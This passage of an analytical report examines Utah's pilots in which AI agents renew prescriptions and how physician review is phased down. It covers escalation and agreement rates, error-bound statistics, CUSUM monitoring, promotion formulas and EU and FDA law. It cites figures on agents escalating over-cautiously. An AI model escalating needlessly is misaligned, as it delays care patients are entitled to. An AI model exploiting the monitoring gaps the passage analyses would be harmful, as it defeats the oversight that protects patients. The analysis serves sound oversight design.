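Phase three is often summarised as a 5–10% check, but clinicians would see far more than 10% of the requests. If the agent keeps escalating 28% of them, the schedule works out like this for every 100 requests:

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to a physician | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Approved by the agent, checked before issue | 72 | 0 | 0 |
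| Approved by the agent, checked after issue | 0 | 72 | 4–7 |
| Approved by the agent, never checked | 0 | 0 | 65–68 |
| Consultation rate | 100% | 100% | 32–35% |

Physicians still read every case in phase two, so the consultation rate doesn't fall. Patients save time, but errors become harder to undo. Physicians start saving time in phase three, when most of the cases they still review are escalations. Doubling the review sample from 5% to 10% adds fewer than 4 reviews per 100 requests, while the agent's escalations account for 28.

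About two-thirds of requests would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. If physicians would object at the same rate as in the first five months, roughly 6 of every 100 requests would be renewals for which one physician would have wanted more information, and about 2 would be renewals that neither of two physicians would have approved. These renewals aren't necessarily errors, but after phase two nobody would request missing information, such as a blood test.

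Doctronic could escalate fewer requests. Physicians judged 69% of its clinical escalations appropriate and 31% over-cautious. If all 28 escalations per 100 requests were clinical and the agent eliminated only the over-cautious ones, it would escalate about 19 per 100, and the consultation rate in phase three would fall to 23–27%.

That is the best case, because physicians labelled these cases over-cautious after reading them, whereas the agent has to recognise them in advance. If the agent becomes less cautious overall, it will probably also stop escalating some cases that need a physician. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. But the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget, and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

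The office also says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". This is hard to reconcile with the companies' costs, because they must give pharmacists a direct line to a professional they employ and give patients free access to a physician. Every escalation therefore uses time that the company pays for. Reporting the escalation rate helps only if someone also examines the cases the agent stopped escalating.

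### Extra visits for riskier drugs

The phases treat a vitamin renewal much like a blood-thinner renewal. In a memorandum of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed additional rules for several drugs about which members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for an irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the agent's list |
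| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before every renewal, and escalate after any "yes". Limit the first renewal to 30 days. Require a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Short, tapering courses of steroids | Never renew automatically |
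| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

These visits would happen however confident the agent was and whatever phase the pilot had reached, so a physician would see everyone who keeps taking the drug. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this for each patient. If a patient gets four 90-day renewals a year, the chance that a physician samples at least one of them is about 19% with a 5% sample and 34% with a 10% sample. The original agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew any drug without seeing a clinician, but leaves the number to be set for each drug.

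It is unclear how much of the proposal the state adopted. The office's FAQ lists the removals of flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, as changes to the contract, but doesn't mention the visits. Its slides for the medical board refer only to a "clarification of process on certain drugs".

In the same memorandum, the office considered whether to require the agent to see a patient's full medical record. The strictest option allowed a renewal only if the agent could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The office preferred a softer rule, under which the agent recommends both retrieving the record and having the appointment on the patient's first or second visit, and records the reason if she declines. For the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, this rule could let the agent see the hospital's letter, but only if she consents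 and the hospital's records are accessible.

The office had a sensible reason for not insisting. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and a strict rule could exclude some of the people who most need another way to renew a prescription. The office also argued that a strict rule would add little safety because the pilot's drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. This argument is weaker, because in the same document the office wants kidney function reassessed for people taking apixaban and a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, and both drugs are on the list.

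### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah's other agreements use the same basic sequence with different numbers. Legion Health's agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's agent goes beyond renewals by diagnosing mild to moderate acne and starting treatment with creams and gels. Details of Legion's schedule come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's come from the office's FAQ and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

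| | Doctronic (original terms) | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| All checked after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampled later | 5–10% monthly | Random sample, monthly | At least 10% monthly |
| Required agreement with physicians | No number | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

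Nolla has the shortest schedule, even though its agent makes the most decisions, because a mistake would do little harm. Its eight acne medicines are all applied to the skin, and the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The cost rule would support less review for such drugs if the agent reliably excluded patients for whom they are unsafe.

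Nolla's agent must block or escalate certain cases regardless of how physicians rate its other work. These "hard stops" include patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding. Legion has hard stops for suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. To advance, an agent like Nolla's must reach 95% agreement and miss no hard stops. Having a separate requirement for hard stops is sensible because an agent could miss a pregnancy in one case out of a hundred and still have an agreement rate of 99%.

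State and press accounts of Nolla's schedule differ. According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the opening stage, and the agent must meet the standard across "hundreds of cases". HealthDay reports one physician and 100 patients. The two-physician rule would strengthen review before prescriptions are issued, provided that neither physician sees the other's decision before making their own.

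#### Is 98% agreement a sensible requirement?

Legion's requirement looks much safer than Nolla's. Legion's agent passes only if the company's physicians disagree with it on no more than 4 of the first 250 requests and 9 of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agent would have failed that test with either of its published agreement rates, 97% and 91%. Only the higher rate would have met Nolla's 95% requirement, so any agreement with a company has to define how it counts a second opinion.

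But a very high threshold may also be the wrong test. If physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time, even an experienced physician in the agent's place would not reach 98%. To reach it, the company would have to choose cases on which nearly everyone agrees, or its reviewers would have to stop raising minor objections.

Reviewers face the most pressure to stop objecting when the company employs them, as Doctronic does, because each objection makes it harder for the company to advance. An independent physician can reduce this conflict, and HealthDay reports that one chosen by the medical board will oversee the prescription reviews in Nolla's pilot. Planting errors to check whether reviewers catch them would also help, but none of the published schedules requires it.

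#### When does review increase again?

A good schedule should also state when to bring physicians back. In Utah's acne and physical-therapy pilots, the company must notify the state within 24 hours of a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. The agent must then stop acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Any reported adverse event or clinical disagreement also gets an immediate review.

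Doctronic's original agreement has no automatic return to full review. The company must report adverse outcomes it learns about, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But ending a pilot is drastic, and officials might hesitate to do it over a worrying but uncertain signal. A rule that restores full review for a month would be easier to use.

The automatic rule still depends on someone noticing the harm, which is easier with a rash from an acne cream than with kidney function that slowly declines after a prescription renewal.

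### August AI and Expect Fitness

In October 2026, Utah announced two further pilots alongside Nolla's. August AI will renew long-term prescriptions for stable adults. Its agent checks Surescripts, looks for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, and screens for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use AI to write home exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that prescribers will at first check August AI's renewals before patients receive them, and in a later phase will check them after patients have received them. Physical therapists will review Expect Fitness's plans in the initial phase.

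The law firm gives no case numbers for either company. HealthDay reports that both companies need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight. Requiring approval lets the state consider problems that an agreement rate would miss, but it makes the schedule less predictable and leaves more to officials' judgment.

Expect Fitness also shows that the right reviewer may not be a physician. Its agent uses a patient's questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes, and then exercises. A physical therapist can judge whether the exercises suit the diagnosis, but if the answers point to the wrong diagnosis, the therapist may not be able to tell without examining the patient.

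### The medical board's objection

The sharpest local criticism came from the physicians and physician assistants on the state's medical board. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of Doctronic's pilot only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because the patient might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

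The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the AI office could modify or cancel it if the agent missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board addressed this objection on 21 May. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter, followed by another to meet with the AI office about how to regulate such pilots.

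Full physician review was a reasonable basis for letting the pilot continue that week. It doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the agent would act before a physician's review or without any. Its value also depends on the reviewing physicians catching the errors, which most physicians failed to do in the simulation with AI-drafted replies.

The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the agent with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. Some clinics approve renewals from a queue, and the state's AI office points to a Utah rule that lets pharmacists provide an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her face to face, and missing records matter most in long-term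 treatment.

National groups mostly sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal-medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, wrote to the board in June with its Utah chapter. They expressed concern about the pilot and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, a milder position than the board's own call for suspension. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals often require individual judgment and that treating them as low-risk administrative work is unsafe.

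The dispute changed how the state runs its pilots. The AI office set up a working group with the board and now presents proposals to it before approval. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting permission. The office has said outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

### Where Doctronic's pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that, seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in phase one and the state had begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. That review could check the agreement rate without relying on the company's own physicians. The state has since removed two drugs and changed the 250-case rule.

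The schedule may have been too long to complete within the 12-month agreement, which began when the parties signed it in October 2025. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the programme went live in December, though most other accounts say January. That left nine or ten months to complete phase one, put another 1,000 patients through phase two and begin sampling. By the programme's seventh month, two or three months of the agreement remained.

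Doctronic can ask for an extension. The signed agreement allows one, of up to 12 months, while the office's FAQ allows two. According to the FAQ, any continuation past October 2026 requires a decision by the office, but the FAQ doesn't record one. In November, HealthDay reported that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest, but didn't mention an extension or a move to phase two.

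## How many cases must be checked before review is reduced?

Utah's schedules let physicians reduce their review after 100, 250 or 1,000 cases. Whether those numbers are large enough depends on how rare an error the clinic needs to rule out.

### The rule of three

A clinician who reviews 250 renewals and finds nothing wrong may have been lucky, and the agent may still make errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The convention is to take, as the upper limit on the error rate, the highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact value, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With more than about 30 cases, this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

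The rule assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a clinician notices only a share c of the errors, the limit rises to 3/(n·c). The last column sets c at 30%, about the share of errors that physicians caught in the AI-drafted messages.

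| Reviews with no error found | Highest plausible error rate, if she catches every error | If she catches 80% | If she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.013% | 0.033% |

Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, even if the reviewer misses nothing. A clinic with 500 renewals a month would need five years to collect them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers software agents that write and run code, warns that rare, serious failures may require more observations than a deployment can ever collect. For a drug with such a risk, a clean record can't justify ending review, and the clinic needs another safeguard, such as a compulsory blood test.

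Drug researchers use the same arithmetic. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who inhaled a painkiller, because finding no liver problems among that many patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems even if the drug caused none, so they added a comparison group who hadn't received it. A clinic that tracks patients' outcomes after renewals has the same difficulty, since some patients' kidneys will get worse no matter who renews their tablets.

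Requiring a perfect record also rules out many good agents. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of completing 250 without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. A clinic can allow for errors by reviewing more cases. To keep the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%, it needs about 395 reviews instead of 250 if it finds one error, and about 525 if it finds two.

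The clinic should set these numbers before testing starts. An agent with a true error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of passing a 250-case test. If the company can restart the test after each failure, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### How many are enough?

The cost rule can turn the limit into a number of cases. Review stops being worth its cost when the error rate falls below roughly (k + f)/(h·c), where k is the cost of a review, f the expected harm from overturning good decisions, h the harm of an error and c the catch rate. After n reviews with no error found, the highest plausible error rate is 3/(n·c). Setting the two equal gives

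**n = 3h / (k + f)**

With the invented prices used earlier, an error costs 1,000 dollars and a review costs 12 dollars in total, so the clinic needs 250 clean reviews. The match with Utah's 250 is a coincidence. If an error costs 5,000 dollars, the clinic needs 1,250 clean reviews, and if an error costs 100,000 dollars, as a major bleed might, the clinic needs 25,000.

The reviewing clinician's catch rate does not change how many cases must be checked. If she misses most errors, her reviews are weak evidence that the agent is safe, but they also prevent little harm, so the clinic loses less by ending them. This is a reason to measure and improve her catch rate before deciding, because the clinic might otherwise stop reviewing a drug that a more attentive reviewer would have made safer.

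The formula treats every renewal in the group alike. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, which quickly become small. If only 10 of 250 clean cardiovascular renewals were for furosemide, the exact formula allows an error rate of up to 26% for that drug. Counting each drug separately solves this, but 20 drugs at 250 cases each require 5,000 reviews. A clinic could instead pool drugs whose renewals go wrong in the same way, such as those that all depend on a recent kidney test.

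### What sampled review can detect

Once the clinic moves to sampled review, clinicians don't see most errors. If a clinician reviews a random 10% of renewals, she has a 90% chance of missing any given error and a 0.9ᵏ chance of missing all k errors. The chance of missing them all first falls below 10% at the 22nd error. The table shows how many errors the agent must make before there is a 90% chance that a clinician has noticed at least one.

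| Share reviewed | Catches every error | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 76 |
| 5% | 45 | 57 | 153 |

If one renewal in 100 is wrong, reviewers must check about 2,200 renewals to find 22 errors and about 15,300 to find 153. Sampling works fairly well for finding a common fault, such as an update that makes the agent misread kidney tests, because dozens of errors will soon accumulate, but it works poorly for a fault that affects one patient in 10,000.

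Establishing a low error rate also takes a long time when clinicians review only a small sample. If they review 5% of renewals, the agent has to complete 5,000 renewals to get 250 reviews that find no errors.

### Agreement isn't correctness

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to Utah's results, because reviewing physicians there recorded whether they agreed with each recommended renewal, rather than whether it was an error. They disagreed with 9% of them, which would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 reviews. Someone has to decide which of those were errors before the clinic can apply the rule of three.

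A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the agreement rate. If a clinician agrees with 95 of 100 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. If a regulator required at least 95 agreements in the first 100 cases, an agent with a true agreement rate of 95% would fail about 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time.

Checking more cases makes the estimated agreement rate more precise, but the rate still doesn't measure safety. An agent that never makes an error would have an agreement rate of 91% if physicians asked for another laboratory result in 9% of its cases. An agent that is wrong in 2% of cases would have an agreement rate of 99.4% if its reviewer noticed 30% of the errors and objected to nothing else. If the requirement were 98%, review would be reduced only for the second agent, even though it is the dangerous one.

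Agreement may also be high only because most requests are easy. If physicians would approve 90% of renewal requests, software that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 90% of the time.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) handles the problem better. Two physicians independently rated all 48 test scenarios, and the researchers measured how often the two agreed. They also compared each physician with the AI, but treated neither as the correct answer. In a separate review, a third physician examined every safety requirement and every point on which two physicians had disagreed. She could see the earlier opinions, so the researchers didn't count hers as another independent rating.

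A clinic could do the same by having two clinicians do blinded reviews of a random sample of renewals. A third would settle any differences between them. Someone would then grade each remaining disagreement with the agent by the harm it could have caused, so that preferring a 60-day supply to a 90-day one doesn't count the same as missing a pregnancy.

### Weighting the sample by risk

A clinic can find more errors with the same number of reviews by sampling risky cases more heavily. In the earlier invented example, the riskiest 200 of 1,000 requests contained 14 of the 20 errors. A random sample of 100 requests would include two errors on average, while a sample of 80 from the riskiest 200 and 20 from the rest would include nearly six.

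She can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting the errors she finds. She reviewed 40% of the risky requests, so each error there counts as 2.5, and 2.5% of the rest, so each error there counts as 40. But finding one error by chance among the requests the agent rated safe can then triple the estimate. The chance that her sample includes any of the six errors in that group also drops from 47% to 14%. Those errors show where the agent's ranking is wrong, so the clinic shouldn't cut that part of the sample too far.

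*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes an example of such a policy. A person reviews every highly critical task and every output with confidence below 70%, spot-checks outputs between 70% and 85%, and samples or skips the rest. The policy relies on the agent's confidence, so it has the weaknesses of that measure. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid some of these weaknesses. The system hides the model's reasoning and proposed diagnosis, then has the same model rate whether the clinical evidence alone is enough to support a diagnosis. This keeps a persuasive but wrong explanation from raising the rating.

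### Tests that look at every case

With a fixed count of 250 cases, the clinic must wait for the last one even if the agent is plainly failing. A sequential test updates the result after each case and accounts for checking the results repeatedly. In the version Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the clinic chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score of which rate better fits the results.

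Suppose an error rate of 0.5% is acceptable and 2% is not, and the clinic accepts a 5% risk of failing an acceptable agent and a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable one. The agent passes after 194 clean reviews if it makes no errors. Each error adds about 91 clean reviews to the requirement. If a third error arrives within the first 80 or so reviews, the agent fails and the clinic can stop the trial.

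After the agent passes, the clinic needs to know whether the agent's performance is getting worse. One suitable tool is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, the clinic could add 54 points for every error it finds and subtract one for every sound renewal, keeping the score at or above zero. The score gets high only when several errors occur close together. With an alarm at 150 points, the chart would detect the rise after roughly 200 reviews on average and give a false alarm once in a few thousand reviews.

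If clinicians review 10% of renewals, it takes 2,000 renewals to reach 200 reviews, and at the higher error rate about 60 of those renewals would be wrong. A clinic that can't accept 60 wrong renewals has to review a larger share or lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) builds a CUSUM chart into software that supervises agents handling referrals and discharges. The chart's baseline comes from an initial period in shadow mode, when the agent drafts actions but can't carry them out. A persistent departure from that baseline automatically lowers the agent's autonomy and sends the remaining work to people. An alarm also sounds if the supervising software starts approving everything the agent proposes when policy hasn't recently changed. This prompts an investigation, although a perfect record would count in an agent's favour under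 Utah's agreement thresholds.

Wu and colleagues haven't used the system in live care. In their bench tests on synthetic and past patient records, the supervising software caught about nine in ten of the faults they planted, but no proposed action passed all its checks, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests therefore can't show how the system would behave once an agent had earned some autonomy. Three of the researchers are inventors on a related patent application.

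### After an update

A model update requires new evidence about how the agent performs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that writes clinical notes. Physicians review every note at first and a sample later, and the hospital evaluates the agent again after a model update or a change in clinical protocol. Wu and colleagues likewise set a new baseline whenever the model changes.

Some people in the industry want approval to cover a principle, such as safe adjustment of blood-pressure medicines, rather than a particular model. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes a workshop where health-system leaders, insurers, developers and officials discussed this idea. Developers could then update the model without a full resubmission, and monitoring would catch any decline in performance.

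The workshop's concern is reasonable. If a drug group gets 100 renewals a month and the company updates its model every quarter, no version will reach 1,250 cases. But monitoring is slow to detect errors, as the 60 wrong renewals in the CUSUM example show, and an update changes the agent for every patient at once.

Replaying old cases is a compromise between the two. Before Wu and colleagues' system adopts a changed rule, it must run the new version on stored cases and check for actions that are newly allowed as well as newly blocked. A clinic could do the same with a new model. Clinicians would need to read only the cases where the decision changed, because the earlier review still applies to the rest. If the clinic replayed 1,250 reviewed renewals and the decision changed in 3%, they would read about 38.

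However, replaying stored cases can't test how the new version interviews patients, because the patients in those cases answered the old version's questions. Clinicians would therefore still need to review every live case for a while after an update.

### How people earn independence

Hospitals also have to decide when to reduce supervision of each trainee doctor. Since Olle ten Cate proposed "entrustable professional activities" in 2005, many medical schools and residency programmes have divided the work into tasks and judged separately how much supervision a trainee needs for each. A trainee may be ready to work alone when admitting patients with pneumonia but not when leading a resuscitation. The usual scale has five levels: observing, acting with a supervisor in the room, acting with a supervisor on call, acting alone, and supervising others.

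These decisions rest more on judgment than on the number of cases checked. Kennedy and colleagues found in 2008 that supervisors considered trainees' knowledge and skill, and also whether they were conscientious, told the truth and knew their own limits. A trainee who asks for help at the right moment can safely work alone sooner. The closest measure of this ability in an agent is its rate of missed escalations, which the agreement rate does not capture.

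Some US states have set minimum rates of chart review for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients under varying degrees of physician supervision. Tennessee has required physicians to review at least 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days. Missouri's minimum has been 10% every two weeks, and 20% for charts that involve controlled substances. California required 5% for some physician assistants until a 2019 law removed the requirement. At the 20%, 10% and 5% rates, a physician would have a 90% chance of reviewing at least one bad chart if there were 11 bad charts in Tennessee, 22 in Missouri and 45 in California.

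These shares were probably never based on evidence. They are round numbers, they differ fourfold for similar work, and they aren't tied to an error rate that the review should detect. They look like compromises between professions. About half of the states let nurse practitioners work without required physician supervision, either immediately or after some experience. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found no clear change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums when states loosened their rules. Those measures are crude, and the study compared whole sets of rules, so it doesn't show whether 5% or 20% is the better share.

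The precedent also applies poorly to software. A nurse practitioner has a degree, has passed a national examination and has treated patients under supervision before the chart reviews begin. Her mistakes affect only her own patients, while a fault in an agent can affect everyone who uses it on the same day. But every review of an agent adds to what the clinic knows about one system, so evidence accumulates much faster than it does for one nurse.

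Several proposals would license AI much as human clinicians are licensed, but they don't specify how many cases clinicians must review. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* includes an interview with Alon Bergman, who proposed such a licence in *JAMA* in 2026 with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. The AI would have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing examinations, then treat a "set patient volume" while clinicians review its cases. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, similarly lets regulators require physician review of "a defined number" of cases before they relax supervision.

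### Testing a promotion formula

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* proposes three stages, in which an AI first raises alerts, then makes recommendations, and finally acts within narrow limits. It requires evidence for each stage but doesn't set a threshold for any of them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) comes closer to a rule that a clinic could apply, though it covers professional work in general rather than medicine specifically. Weber and Taneja work for a company that builds such systems.

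The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first, a person reviews every draft in isolation. Next, the person approves each output before it takes effect, and finally the agent acts alone while software monitors it. Reviewers' corrections are counted in blocks of consecutive outputs. The agent can move up a level only if its correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three blocks earlier. If the clinic has a validated scoring tool, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too far or the cases become too unfamiliar.

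Automatic demotion and separate levels for each skill are sensible, but the formula compares poorly with the numbers above. Weber and Taneja don't specify block size. If each block had 50 renewals, even one with no corrections would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

Requiring an agent to improve also causes problems. An agent that needed no corrections three blocks ago can't do better now, so a flawless agent would never qualify for less review. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 5% would appear to improve about 40% of the time by chance. A clinic should drop this condition and require only that the error rate be low enough.

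The correction rate can also fall because the reviewer is tiring. Suppose the agent makes errors in 5% of cases throughout, while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. The correction rate then falls from 4% to 1.5%, and the agent appears ready for less review. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend occasionally planting test errors, but their formula doesn't use the results. A clinic could use them to measure the reviewer's catch rate, then divide the correction rate by it to estimate the agent's error rate, which is 5% in both periods.

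The automatic demotion has the same gap as HetMedAgent's self-adjusting threshold. Once the agent acts alone, clinicians can correct few of its ordinary outputs, so demotion would depend on the monitoring software detecting a problem. The clinic would again have to keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's solo decisions.

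## Who may set the consultation rate, and who answers for the result?

There is little legal guidance on choosing the numbers in a promotion formula. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance sets a consultation rate for medical agents. Some US state laws reserve particular decisions for licensed professionals, which amounts to a rate of 100% for those decisions.

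### Europe requires oversight but sets no rate

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

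The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The wording is open to dispute for a prescribing agent. A company could claim that sampled review complies because a clinician can reverse any renewal, and a regulator could reply that she can't reverse the renewals left out of the sample because she never sees them.

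Article 14 also names automation bias, the only cognitive bias in the Act, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan who did worse with flawed advice had completed 20 hours of AI training. A limit on reviews per hour might help more. Article 14 doesn't require one, but the company that sells an agent could set it, because the company must identify the oversight measures, including any that the clinic has to carry out.

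These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, which is true of the vast majority. The duties were due to start in August 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that amendments now in force delay them to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and guidance weren't ready.

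They may also change before then. The Commission has proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, reports that the European Parliament's health committee supported removing requirements that duplicate the device rules in December 2026. But the committee wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

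### The FDA's exemption for software that advises

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software that advises clinicians. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists four conditions for the exemption. The two most relevant here are that the software must make its recommendations to a healthcare professional and must let her review the basis for them herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

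An agent that sends renewals to a pharmacy without involving a clinician doesn't meet those conditions. But they cover what the software is intended to do, so a product could qualify even if clinicians in practice approve nearly everything and catch only 30% of its errors.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software can now qualify if it gives only one recommendation, whereas the 2022 version required more than one. This may make careless approval easier, since a clinician who sees two options at least has to choose between them. Software still counts as a device if clinicians must respond quickly, for example within 24 hours. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency's existing policies still cover device software that patients use.

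The guidance also warns about automation bias. Cooley fairly objects that the FDA supports this warning only with a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, but the more recent trials with radiologists and physicians also support it.

### May software authorise a prescription?

Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh set out two questions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that an agent renewing prescriptions alone raises under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They argue that Doctronic's agent "should probably be considered a device", according to extracts in gutsandgrowth's blog post *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Gerke explains in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that a device would typically need FDA authorisation before reaching the market, even for a pilot.

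Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* reports their position but argues that the agent meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Doctronic's marketing could support either side. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". That sounds like practising medicine, but it also describes software that makes treatment decisions, and the FDA ordinarily regulates such software.

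The same Act also limits who may authorise a renewal. A pharmacy commits an offence called misbranding if it dispenses a prescription drug without an order from a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a licensed human. Utah can waive its own licensing rules, but Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven technology lawful at the federal level. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under certain conditions.

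The two objections would affect the consultation rate differently. If the only problem is that the agent is an unauthorised device, the FDA could examine the evidence and allow it to work with few consultations, as it did in 2018 for the program that screens for diabetic eye disease. If only a licensed human may authorise a renewal, one would have to review every renewal before it was issued, however strong the evidence of the agent's safety. Even phase two of Doctronic's schedule would then be unlawful, because physicians would see each renewal only after the pharmacy had received it.

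A company might try to get around this by having a physician sign a protocol in advance that authorises the agent to renew prescriptions, as many clinics do for nurses. But software, unlike a nurse, doesn't hold a licence, so a court might not accept the comparison.

So far the FDA has not intervened. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and told Politico the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. In July a spokesperson said the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping patients safe, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story on KSL. Public Citizen quotes a prediction in the journal article that "nothing will happen" if the FDA doesn't act against Doctronic.

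The FDA could still change its position. Its former chief counsel, Lowell Schiller, told Politico that the agency might defer to states, as it has on medical marijuana, or might eventually require the technology to comply. A company that cuts physician review now therefore risks having to restore it at short notice.

### Decisions that states reserve for clinicians

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional may use AI to draft treatment plans but must review and approve each one before it is issued. The ban on AI conducting therapy applies even if a professional reviews the AI's work.

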